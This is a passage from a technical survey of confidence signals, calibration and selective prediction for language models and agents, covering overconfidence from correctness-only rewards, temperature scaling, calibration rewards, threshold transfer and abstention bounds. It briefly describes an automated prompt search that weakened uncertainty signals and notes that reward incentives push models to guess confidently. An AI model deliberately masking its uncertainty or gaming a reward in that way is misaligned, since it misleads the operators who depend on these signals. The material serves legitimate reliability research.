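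Müller and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about agreement. They collected 685,000 responses, some thousands of tokens long, from up to 20 models, and found agreement well calibrated where the other signals failed. This seems to contradict the third prediction, but differences between the two experiments may explain why. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately as right or wrong, so its errors couldn't scatter over many answers. Their main summary measure is also the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even for a score that was always 20 points too low.

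An operator can allow for a constant offset when setting the threshold, but not for one that changes later.

Token probabilities after reasoning differed by developer. In OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, the reasoning settled on one option early, and the probability of the final letter was then close to 1. In DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the reasoning covered several options and the probabilities stayed spread out. Their calibration was similar to or better than that of the base models. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers haven't published enough detail to test it. Ma and colleagues found almost no spread in the probabilities of Qwen3-8B-Thinking's answer tokens on hard mathematics, so the pattern may not hold for every Qwen3 model or task.

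### Why rewards for correct answers produce overconfidence

Much post-training uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and similar tasks, the score is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose the training data supports a 70% chance that the painter was born in 1841 and a 30% chance of 1847. A model that gives the two dates in those proportions is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while a model that always answers 1841 is right 70% of the time. The second model therefore gets more reward, and its ten samples all agree even though the answer has a 30% chance of being wrong. The first model has the lower pretraining loss, because a model that gives 1847 no probability has an infinite loss whenever 1847 is the right answer.

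Stated confidence has no effect on this reward, so training doesn't keep it close to accuracy. Abstaining and answering wrongly both receive zero, so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than declining.

Training on human preferences can add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research finding that reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters, often give higher scores to answers that express high confidence, whether or not those answers are right.

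*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* compares reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers with training that imitates example answers. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy more but left the models highly overconfident. Imitation gave better-calibrated confidence, as the theory would suggest.

### Rescaling the probabilities afterwards

The simplest repair is *temperature scaling*, the correction that Ma and colleagues applied to mathematics answers. The usual method picks the temperature $\tau$ that minimises the average loss on a set of marked answers:

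$$\min_{\tau > 0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p^{(\tau)}_{y_i}(x_i)$$

Here $p^{(\tau)}_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the rescaled probability of the right answer to question $x_i$.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested how well a temperature fitted on one set of questions works on others, using four older models that had been through preference training. The table gives calibration errors on multiple-choice questions. In the last two columns, the repair used data from a general set of instructions and answers. CALM, their own method, retrains the model with an objective that discourages very concentrated probabilities.

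| Model | No repair | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from other data | CALM, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

Temperature scaling worked for all four models on similar questions, but on other data it made two of them worse than no repair. CALM lowered the error for all four, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and the results for Llama and Mistral varied considerably between training runs.

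Other methods also change the training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) proposes another round of fine-tuning on questions from the relevant domain. When Jin and colleagues used this method with the general data, the error rose for Vicuna and OLMo. *CATTO* (2026) adds a calibration term to preference training itself. It reports lower calibration error than plain DPO inside and outside the training domain, with no loss of accuracy on five question sets.

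Müller and colleagues point out that temperature scaling can't restore a ranking that post-training has destroyed. If a model gives 99% to its chosen answer on every two-option question, rescaling lowers all of these values by the same amount.

### Putting confidence into the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward instead. In their method, called *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence $q$. The reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the squared error of the confidence:

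$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. In the painter example, answering 1841 with 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, compared with 0.40 for the same answer with 100% confidence and 0.09 for 1847 with 30% confidence. The best policy is therefore to give the likeliest answer and state its true probability.

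The correctness term is essential because, with the squared error alone, a model could earn a perfect score by writing an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score would bring back that problem, since an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberate mistake. The squared error avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

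Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the answers to many questions were uncertain. They tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: accuracy (%) | Other sets: calibration error | Other sets: AUROC |
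|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, token probabilities | 63.0 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

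After training with the correctness reward alone, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers on HotpotQA and the other datasets, so the model must have been stating close to 100% confidence in almost every answer. RLCR nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets it roughly halved the error, to 0.21, which is still large. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

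RLCR isn't clearly the best choice for an operator who only needs to rank answers to familiar questions. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's token probabilities had the highest AUROC, at 0.72, despite their very poor calibration. RLCR ranked answers better on the unfamiliar questions.

A second experiment, with training on mathematics, gave a similar result. On mathematics, the error was 0.26 with the correctness reward and 0.10 with RLCR. On other tasks, it was 0.49 with the correctness reward and 0.25 with RLCR. A version of RLCR that first trained the model to imitate examples of uncertainty analysis had errors of 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on other tasks, but its accuracy outside mathematics fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

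The improvement came mostly from the reward. When the researchers told the HotpotQA model to skip the uncertainty analysis, its error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone lowered that model's error only from 0.37 to 0.34. All these tests used one fairly small model, so they don't show how well the method works in models as large as current commercial ones.

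### A new model with an old threshold

A threshold depends on how scores relate to correctness, and post-training changes that relation even if users keep asking the same questions. Suppose a model is given 100 questions. On 50 of them, its samples agree 95% of the time and the majority answer is right 95% of the time. On the other 50, both figures are 60%. With a threshold of 80% agreement, the system answers only the first 50 and gets 5% of them wrong.

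The provider then releases an update that gives the same majority answers but repeats them more consistently. Agreement rises to 98% on the first kind of question and 85% on the second. The system now answers all 100 questions, and 22.5% of its answers are wrong. The accuracy of the majority answers and the order of the scores have not changed, so measuring accuracy and AUROC would not reveal the problem.

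Switching reasoning on or off, or fine-tuning the model on company documents, can have the same effect. After any of these changes, the operator has to run the calibration questions through the new version, grade its answers and choose the threshold again.

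## How the signals hold up on other tasks, other prompts and multi-step work

A threshold can also fail when the questions change but the model stays the same. The best signal also depends on the questions, since one that works well on trivia can be no better than chance on code.

### Rankings that change with the task

Agnimo and colleagues tested their 46 signals on four tasks: answers based on supplied documents, short factual questions, long factual answers, and questions about things that don't exist, where the right response is to reject the premise. They used Mistral 7B and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. They chose these small, old models because the document task has human labels only for answers from a fixed set of older models.

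The researchers ranked the signals on each task and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of signals that two rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated ones have a tau of about 0. For a given model, the average tau between tasks was only 0.09 to 0.13. So the better of two signals on one task was also the better one on another task about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

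Rankings were more stable when the task stayed the same and the model changed. Tau was 0.71 for long answers and 0.66 for short questions, but only 0.34 for the document task and 0.30 for the task about things that don't exist. Many of the 46 signals are close variants, so small chance differences could reorder them. But the high agreement between models on two of the tasks suggests that chance isn't the main reason rankings changed between tasks.

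The worst signals were easier to predict than the best. Two scores measure how unusual an answer's internal representation is, and they were among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Claim-conditioned probability did comparatively well across tasks, as did a score that combines sequence probability with disagreement among samples. Both ranked answers much like sequence probability alone, with rank correlations of at least 0.78, so an operator could reasonably try sequence probability first.

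Newer models show the same dependence on the task. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 methods on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models and on DeepSeek-V3. They used trivia, school mathematics and short programming problems. These are some of the AUROC values for models that answered without reasoning first:

| Signal | Qwen3 4B: trivia | Qwen3 4B: maths | Qwen3 4B: code | Llama 3.2 1B: trivia | Llama 3.2 1B: maths | Llama 3.2 1B: code |
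|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Average similarity of samples | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Stated confidence | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Average similarity, which the paper calls Deg, ranked in the top two overall across seven metrics and the Qwen3 and Llama models, but it was close to chance for Qwen3 4B on mathematics and code. P(True) had the highest AUROC of these five signals for Qwen3 4B on trivia, but was barely better than guessing for Llama 3.2 1B. The code test has only 164 problems, so each value from it is uncertain by about 0.05.

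The signals' mathematics results for Qwen3 4B aren't directly comparable. Without reasoning, the model got about 4% of the problems right. At that accuracy, even a perfect ranking of the answers would average about 17% accuracy over all rejection rates. Ou and colleagues report 31% for stated confidence and 38% for P(True), so they apparently scored these two signals on a different, more accurate set of answers.

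### Length and the choice of judge

Longer answers contain more claims and so more chances to be wrong. On the document task, 27% of Llama 2 13B's answers in the shortest fifth contained an unsupported passage, compared with 85% in the longest fifth. Counting tokens gave an AUROC of 0.75 for this model, higher than any of the 46 signals. The best signal, a score computed from the model's attention weights, reached 0.69.

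A simplified example shows how answer length can inflate a score's AUROC. Suppose half of a model's answers are short and 30% of them are wrong, while the other half are long and 80% of them are wrong. A score that only separates long answers from short ones has an AUROC of 0.75, although it does not distinguish wrong long answers from correct long ones. If a company uses the system only for long reports, the same score has an AUROC of 0.5.

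To check for this, Agnimo and colleagues divided the answers into five bands by length. Within a band, token count had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. Sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability still worked for Mistral, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 in every band, but were near or below chance for both Llama models. Length therefore can't explain all of the signals' success. An operator can make the same comparison to find out how much it explains.

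The way answers are marked can also favour a signal. Word-overlap labels, for example, favour the plain sum of log-probabilities. Agnimo and colleagues tested whether their choice of judge, the model that marks the answers, affected the results by replacing Llama with Qwen. The two judges largely agreed on the short questions and on the questions about things that don't exist. Qwen found fewer errors in long answers but ranked them in much the same order, so the comparison of signals hardly changed.

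This is more reassuring for choosing a signal than for setting a threshold. If one judge finds errors in 10% of the accepted answers and another finds them in 6%, the same threshold meets an 8% error limit only according to the second judge. Agreement between judges also doesn't show that their labels are right, because different models often make the same mistakes.

### Moving a threshold to another dataset

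Bakman and colleagues tested how well thresholds for 19 signals carry over to new questions. They chose the thresholds on 500 labelled answers from one dataset and applied them to 1,000 answers to trivia questions from another. The table gives the average recall error, which is how far the thresholds missed their targets for catching wrong answers. The column headings show which dataset the thresholds came from.

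| Signal | Llama 3 8B: trivia | Llama 3 8B: searches | Llama 3 8B: maths | GPT-4o-mini: trivia | GPT-4o-mini: searches | GPT-4o-mini: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Average similarity of samples | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.142 |
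| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| LARS, a trained scorer | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.289 |

For comparison, a system that flagged every answer regardless of the target would have an error of 0.5. P(True) on Llama 3 8B had an error of 0.035 when the threshold came from other trivia questions and 0.255 when it came from mathematics questions. The trivia scores, and therefore their AUROC, were the same in both cases. Stated confidence did badly for Llama even without a change of dataset, probably because its values fall on a few round numbers.

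The reverse test gave similar results. When thresholds set on trivia were applied to mathematics, the error was 0.260 for P(True) on Llama and 0.395 for LARS on GPT-4o-mini, even though LARS had been trained on all three kinds of question.

Semantic entropy was among the few signals with an error below 0.10 in every test. But a low error alone doesn't make a signal useful. A random number would have an error close to zero, because a threshold that flags 80% of wrong answers on one dataset would flag about 80% on any other, along with about 80% of the right answers. An operator therefore needs to check both that the threshold flags a similar share of wrong answers on new data and that the signal tends to score wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones.

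GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B are now old, so the exact errors may not apply to current models. Ou and colleagues used some newer models, but none of their seven metrics measures what happens when a threshold chosen on one dataset is used on another.

### Typos, earlier messages and instructions

Bakman and colleagues varied prompts without changing the underlying question. They added three earlier questions and answers to the conversation, introduced one or two typos, or told the model to sound confident, and measured the effect with the prediction rejection ratio.

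Typos and earlier messages in the conversation had little effect on most signals. The main exception was a score based on attention weights, which got worse when there were earlier messages. For GPT-4o-mini, earlier mathematics problems improved the token-probability scores on new problems, perhaps because the earlier ones served as worked examples.

The instruction to sound confident weakened the signals more. The researchers told Llama to avoid hesitation and give clear answers "with conviction". For GPT-4o-mini, they used an automated search to find the wording that most reduced the performance of three chosen signals. Token-probability scores for GPT-4o-mini lost the most performance, while agreement among samples lost less.

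The GPT-4o-mini result is closer to a deliberate attack than an ordinary prompt change. But companies often tell chatbots to sound confident, and the Llama instruction is a plausible example. The prediction rejection ratio depends only on the order of the scores, so these tests don't show whether an old threshold would still work after a typo or in a longer conversation.

### Claims in long answers and combined signals

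Bakman and colleagues also adapted the signals to answers that contain many claims. Scoring each claim as a reply to the original question worked worst. Scoring it as a reply to a new question, written to fit the claim, worked better. Having the model answer the new question itself generally helped more. If the model's answer matched the claim, the claim received that answer's score, and otherwise it counted as very uncertain. Averaging over five questions per claim improved the results further, but the signals still ranked claims less well than they ranked short trivia answers.

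Combining signals can help when no single one is reliable. The researchers used 100 labelled answers to put all 19 signals on a common scale, then averaged them. For GPT-4o-mini on trivia, this raised the prediction rejection ratio from 0.77 for the best single signal to 0.83. For Llama on mathematics, the average reached 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the best signal, but a weighted combination fitted to the labels reached 0.75. The labels came from the same kind of question as the test, so these results don't show that a combination would work better on new kinds of question.

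### Scoring an agent's whole run

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in several steps, for example by looking up an order, checking the refund policy and then issuing a refund. A single wrong action can spoil the result, so the operator needs a score for the whole run.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, adapted the familiar uncertainty signals to multi-step runs. They tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini and the newer Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3, on 478 tasks. The tasks involved using software tools or helping simulated customers of a shop, an airline or a telecoms company.

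Token probabilities give a separate score for each action, and these must be combined to score a whole run. If three actions score 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95, the average is 0.82, the lowest is 0.60 and the last is 0.95. No way of combining them worked in every case. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over the actions and 0.23 when taken from the first action alone. Across all token-probability scores, 91 of 240 AUROC results were below 0.5, meaning that failed runs tended to get higher confidence than successful ones.

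Agreement requires running the whole task again. One measure compares the set $S$ of action types in the original run with the set $S_j$ in each of $m$ repeats:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{|S \cap S_j|}{|S \cup S_j|}$$

If the original run looks up the order, checks the policy and issues a refund, a repeat that skips the policy check shares two of the three action types and scores 0.67. The score doesn't change if one run refunds $10 and the other $100. Another version uses a separate model to read both transcripts and decide whether the runs reached the same outcome.

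The third approach shows the model its own transcript and asks whether the run succeeded. The average AUROC values were:

| Source of the score | Extra runs | Extra model calls | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Model's assessment of its own run | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Agreement between actions | 3 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Agreement between final messages | 3 | 6 | 0.60 |
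| Agreement judged by another model | 3 | 3 | 0.69 |

Where a row covers several variants, its average is too favourable because it uses the best variant for each model and dataset, which an operator couldn't know in advance. The effect is largest for token probabilities, which have the most variants. On the customer-service tasks, the best simple combination rule averaged only 0.53 when the same rule was used throughout.

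Asking the model about its own run is a reasonable first choice because it takes little compute, but it also failed on some tasks. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on the tool-use tasks and fell as low as 0.23 on the airline tasks. The airline figures are imprecise because there were only 50 tasks, and Bouchard and Chauhan warn against reading much into small differences.

Agreement has the same weakness with agents as with single answers. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of the telecoms tasks, so most comparisons were between two failed runs, and the judge's agreement score had an AUROC of 0.34. Repeating a run may also be impossible in real use, since the second run could send another email or delete another file.

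### How errors build up over a run

One way to score a run is to multiply the confidence values of its steps. Twenty steps with 95% confidence each give $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, which is the chance that every step succeeds if the confidence values are accurate and the errors are independent.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use a coin to show why accurate confidence in each step isn't enough. Suppose a run has two steps and both succeed if a coin lands heads. Each step has a 50% chance of success, and multiplying gives 25%, but the whole run succeeds half the time. If the first step needs heads and the second needs tails, each still has a 50% chance, but the run always fails. For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the correct formula is

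$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2)$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are 1 for success and 0 for failure. The covariance is 0.25 in the first case and −0.25 in the second.

Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out chores in up to 50 steps. A planning program marked a step as wrong if it moved the agent further from its goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the actual success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs had no wrong step by then. After 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. Multiplication underestimated the agent's reliability because errors clustered in some runs.

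Overconfidence in single steps has the opposite effect. If a model states 95% confidence in each of four independent steps but is right 85% of the time, multiplying gives an 81% chance that all four are right, when the true chance is 52%. In tests with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found that multiplying raised the calibration error from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In the one set of chains where errors were clearly correlated, overconfidence in single answers added about ten times as much error as the correlation did. But the questions in those chains were unrelated to each other, so the correlation is probably stronger in real tasks.

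The product also treats every error as final, although an agent can sometimes undo a mistake. In ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first one came about 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models stated about 85% confidence in that action. In roughly six of ten such runs, the agent later returned to a position at least as good as the one before the error, but no more than one in ten of these runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps used in recovering.

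### Overconfidence late in a run

The same study asked agents at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed. It covered ALFWorld and HotpotQA, where the agent has six steps to search for facts and give an answer. The last two columns show the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, so a positive number means overconfidence.

| Model and task | Success rate | Early in the run | Late in the run |
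|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.657 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.717 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.514 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.317 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four agents were much too confident late in the run. Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts, though its early forecasts were already too high. Qwen2.5-32B went from too little confidence to too much, but a single calibration error over all steps, 0.125, does not show this change.

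The longest runs mostly fail. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77% of the runs that ended after three steps, but in only 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. An agent that keeps forecasting the same chance of success therefore becomes overconfident as a run continues, because the easy runs have already ended.

This makes the step number a useful baseline. In ALFWorld, a simple formula using only the step number had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 for Llama, while the agents' own forecasts scored 0.53 and 0.29. On HotpotQA, where runs are short, the step number had little value and Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better. A fair baseline can use only the steps taken so far, because the total length of a run isn't known until it ends and would reveal part of the outcome.

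### What 25 labelled runs can improve

A small number of labelled runs can correct the average level of confidence. Lin and colleagues fitted two corrections to small samples of the Qwen2.5-32B runs on HotpotQA. One rescaled the agent's forecasts to match its success rate, and the other ignored the forecasts and used only the step number. Both had a lower calibration error than the original forecasts in about three quarters of the repeated trials with 25 labelled runs, and in almost all of them with 200.

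More labels didn't improve the ranking of runs. The AUROC of the step number stayed near 0.56, and rescaling only recovered the ranking that the original forecasts already had. Rescaling also didn't remove the overconfidence late in a run, because it applied the same correction at every step.

For Llama's runs in ALFWorld, rescaling cut the calibration error from 0.650 to below 0.001, but only by giving nearly every forecast the same value, about 11%. The AUROC was then 0.498.

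Twenty-five runs are also too few to set a threshold with much confidence. At Qwen2.5-32B's success rate, only about nine of them would fail, so missing one more failure would lower the measured share of failures caught by 11 percentage points.

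## Selective prediction: answering only above a threshold

Whichever signal a system uses, its operator must decide how high the score has to be before the system answers. Statisticians studied this decision long before language models existed. They called the choice to abstain the *reject option*, and the field is now called selective prediction.

The oldest rule compares costs. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs $c_e$, and an abstention costs $c_a$, perhaps because a person then has to handle the question. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_e$, so the system should answer when

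$$(1-p)\,c_e < c_a, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > 1 - \frac{c_a}{c_e}$$

If a wrong answer costs a company $50 and a staff member's time costs $5, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. If a wrong answer costs $200, the threshold rises to 97.5%.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) traces this approach to papers from 1957 and 1970 by C. K. Chow, who assumed that the probabilities were fully known. The operator of a language model has only an estimate of $p$, and often no good estimate of how harmful a wrong answer or an abstention would be. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to quantify the harm from either a mistake or a handover.

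The alternative to the cost-based model is to limit the error rate among the answers given and answer as many questions as possible within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model. It also leads to a threshold, because for any given number of answers, answering the questions with the lowest chance of error produces the fewest errors. But the score now only has to rank the answers well, and the operator can find the threshold from labelled data.

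### The trade-off curve

El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a rule by its answer rate, which they call coverage, and its selective risk. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 24 wrong. When its answers are sorted by confidence into five groups of 20, the groups contain 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 errors, from most to least confident.

| Answer rate | Wrong answers given | Selective risk | Overall risk |
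|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 40% | 3 | 7.5% | 3% |
| 60% | 6 | 10% | 6% |
| 80% | 12 | 15% | 12% |
| 100% | 24 | 24% | 24% |

Plotting selective risk against answer rate gives the *risk–coverage curve*. If selective risk is limited to 10%, the system can answer 60 questions and withholds 18 wrong answers and 22 right ones.

A limit on overall risk is easier to meet. With a 12% limit, the system could answer 80 questions, but 15% of those answers would be wrong.

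Selective risk doesn't always fall as the threshold rises. If a model repeats a few misconceptions with full confidence, the error rate among the answers it gives can be highest at the strictest thresholds.

### The minimum abstention

A better signal would let the system in the example answer more than 60 questions, but there is a limit that no signal can exceed. Let $m$ be the base error rate, $a$ the highest acceptable selective risk and $r$ the answer rate. The wrong answers that the system gives make up at most $ar$ of all questions. The wrong answers it withholds make up at most $1-r$, since it withholds only that many answers in total. Together they must account for all the errors:

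$$m \le a r + (1 - r)$$

Rearranging gives $r \le (1-m)/(1-a)$, so the system must abstain on at least

$$1 - r \;\ge\; \frac{m-a}{1-a}$$

With a base error rate of $m = 0.24$ and a target error rate of $a = 0.10$, the model must decline at least 0.14 / 0.90, or 15.6%, of questions. With $m = 0.80$ and the same target, it must decline at least 0.70 / 0.90, or 78%. If the base error rate is at or below the target, the minimum is zero.

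A perfect ranking reaches this limit, apart from rounding. In the example, the system would give all 76 right answers and 8 wrong ones, for a selective risk of 9.5%, and abstain on the other 16 questions. With the actual signal, it had to abstain on 40, so imperfect ranking accounts for about 24 of those abstentions.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, states the limit in this form for language models and credits the underlying theory to Chow, El-Yaniv and Wiener, and later work on the reject option. Kotte also extends the limit to graded losses. If the worst possible answer has a loss of $M$ instead of 1, the minimum abstention rate becomes $(m-a)/(M-a)$. With $M = 0.5$, the first case above would require abstaining on at least 35% of questions, because each withheld answer removes at most half a point of loss.

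This result limits only how many questions a system can answer, although Kotte calls it an impossibility result. A model that is wrong 80% of the time can still meet a 10% error target if its signal reliably picks out some of the right answers. Without such a signal, no threshold meets the target. This happens with sample agreement if a quarter of the unanimous answers are wrong and the other answers are no more accurate.

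When no errors are allowed ($a = 0$), the formula gives a minimum abstention of $m$, the share of wrong answers. But a classifier that has to learn from examples may need to abstain far more often. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that guaranteeing with certainty that it makes no errors can require it to reject every case, even if it is a simple linear classifier and the data has no labelling noise.

### From a past error rate to a guarantee

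Suppose the 100 questions in the table are the calibration set, and the operator chooses the threshold that accepted 60 answers with 6 errors. The true selective risk at that threshold could well be above the observed 10%. If it were 15%, a sample of 60 answers would still contain 6 or fewer errors 18% of the time. The operator also chose this threshold because its results looked good, and trying more thresholds makes it more likely that at least one will look good by luck.

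Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for both problems. For a threshold that accepted $n$ calibration answers, $k$ of them wrong, they find the error rate $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^{\,j} (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate is $b$. If the true rate were higher than $b$, $k$ or fewer errors would occur with probability below $\delta$. For a threshold fixed in advance, the true selective risk is therefore at most $b$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of calibration questions.

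With $\delta = 0.1$, 6 errors in 60 answers give a bound of 16.9%. The strictest threshold in the table had 1 error in 20 answers, but its bound is higher, at 18.1%, because the sample is smaller. None of the five thresholds can guarantee a 10% limit with only 100 calibration questions.

Testing several thresholds requires a stricter test of each. If the operator tests five, dividing $\delta$ by five keeps the total chance of a wrong bound below 10%. Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 questions, with errors in the same proportions. The strictest threshold then has 10 errors in 200 answers and a bound of 9.2%, so it passes. The next has 30 errors in 400 answers and a bound of 10.7%, so it fails. The system can answer 20% of questions with a guarantee, although the raw error rates suggested it could answer 60%.

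Geifman and El-Yaniv keep the number of tests small with a binary search, which needs 10 steps for 1,000 questions. They tried the method on image classifiers, using about 5,000 labelled images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to check it, with $\delta = 0.001$. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the classifier had a base error rate of about 6.5%. With a target of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. It abstained on the other 21.4%, while the minimum for that target would be 5.5%.

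The bound holds even if the score is uncalibrated or poor. With a poor score, the system answers fewer questions, or no threshold passes. But the proof assumes that calibration questions and future questions are independent draws from the same distribution.

### An early test on unfamiliar questions

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested what happens when users also ask questions unlike those the model was trained on. They trained BERT, a small language model by today's standards, to find answers in passages from the SQuAD dataset. Half of their test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets.

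The same confidence corresponded to different accuracy in the two halves. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions but only 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. A single threshold therefore let through too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. Rejecting every unfamiliar question would have discarded many correct answers, because the model got 40% to 50% of these questions right on most datasets.

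To address this, they trained a second, simple classifier to predict whether an answer was correct. It used the model's top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They trained it on SQuAD questions and on questions from a third dataset, which stood in for the unfamiliar ones. With 80% accuracy required, the system could answer 56.1% of questions using this classifier, 53.7% using a classifier trained on SQuAD alone, and 48.2% using the model's own probability.

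The minimum-abstention formula shows how many more questions the model could have answered. The model got about 60% of the mixed questions right, so at 80% accuracy it could answer at most 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%, of them. This matches the "best possible" figure of 74.9% that Kamath and colleagues report.

These answer rates come from the test questions themselves, so they compare how well the methods rank answers. They don't show whether a threshold chosen beforehand would have kept accuracy at 80%.

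### Scoring rules that reward abstention

Instead of relying on an operator's threshold, a model can decide for itself when to say "I don't know". How often this is the better choice depends on how its answers are scored. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that common benchmarks encourage guessing. Nine of the ten they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining, so guessing was always the better choice.

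They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level $t$, and scoring it accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. Answering then has a positive expected score when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ reduces this to $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. This is the old cost rule, with the penalty set so that the threshold is $t$.

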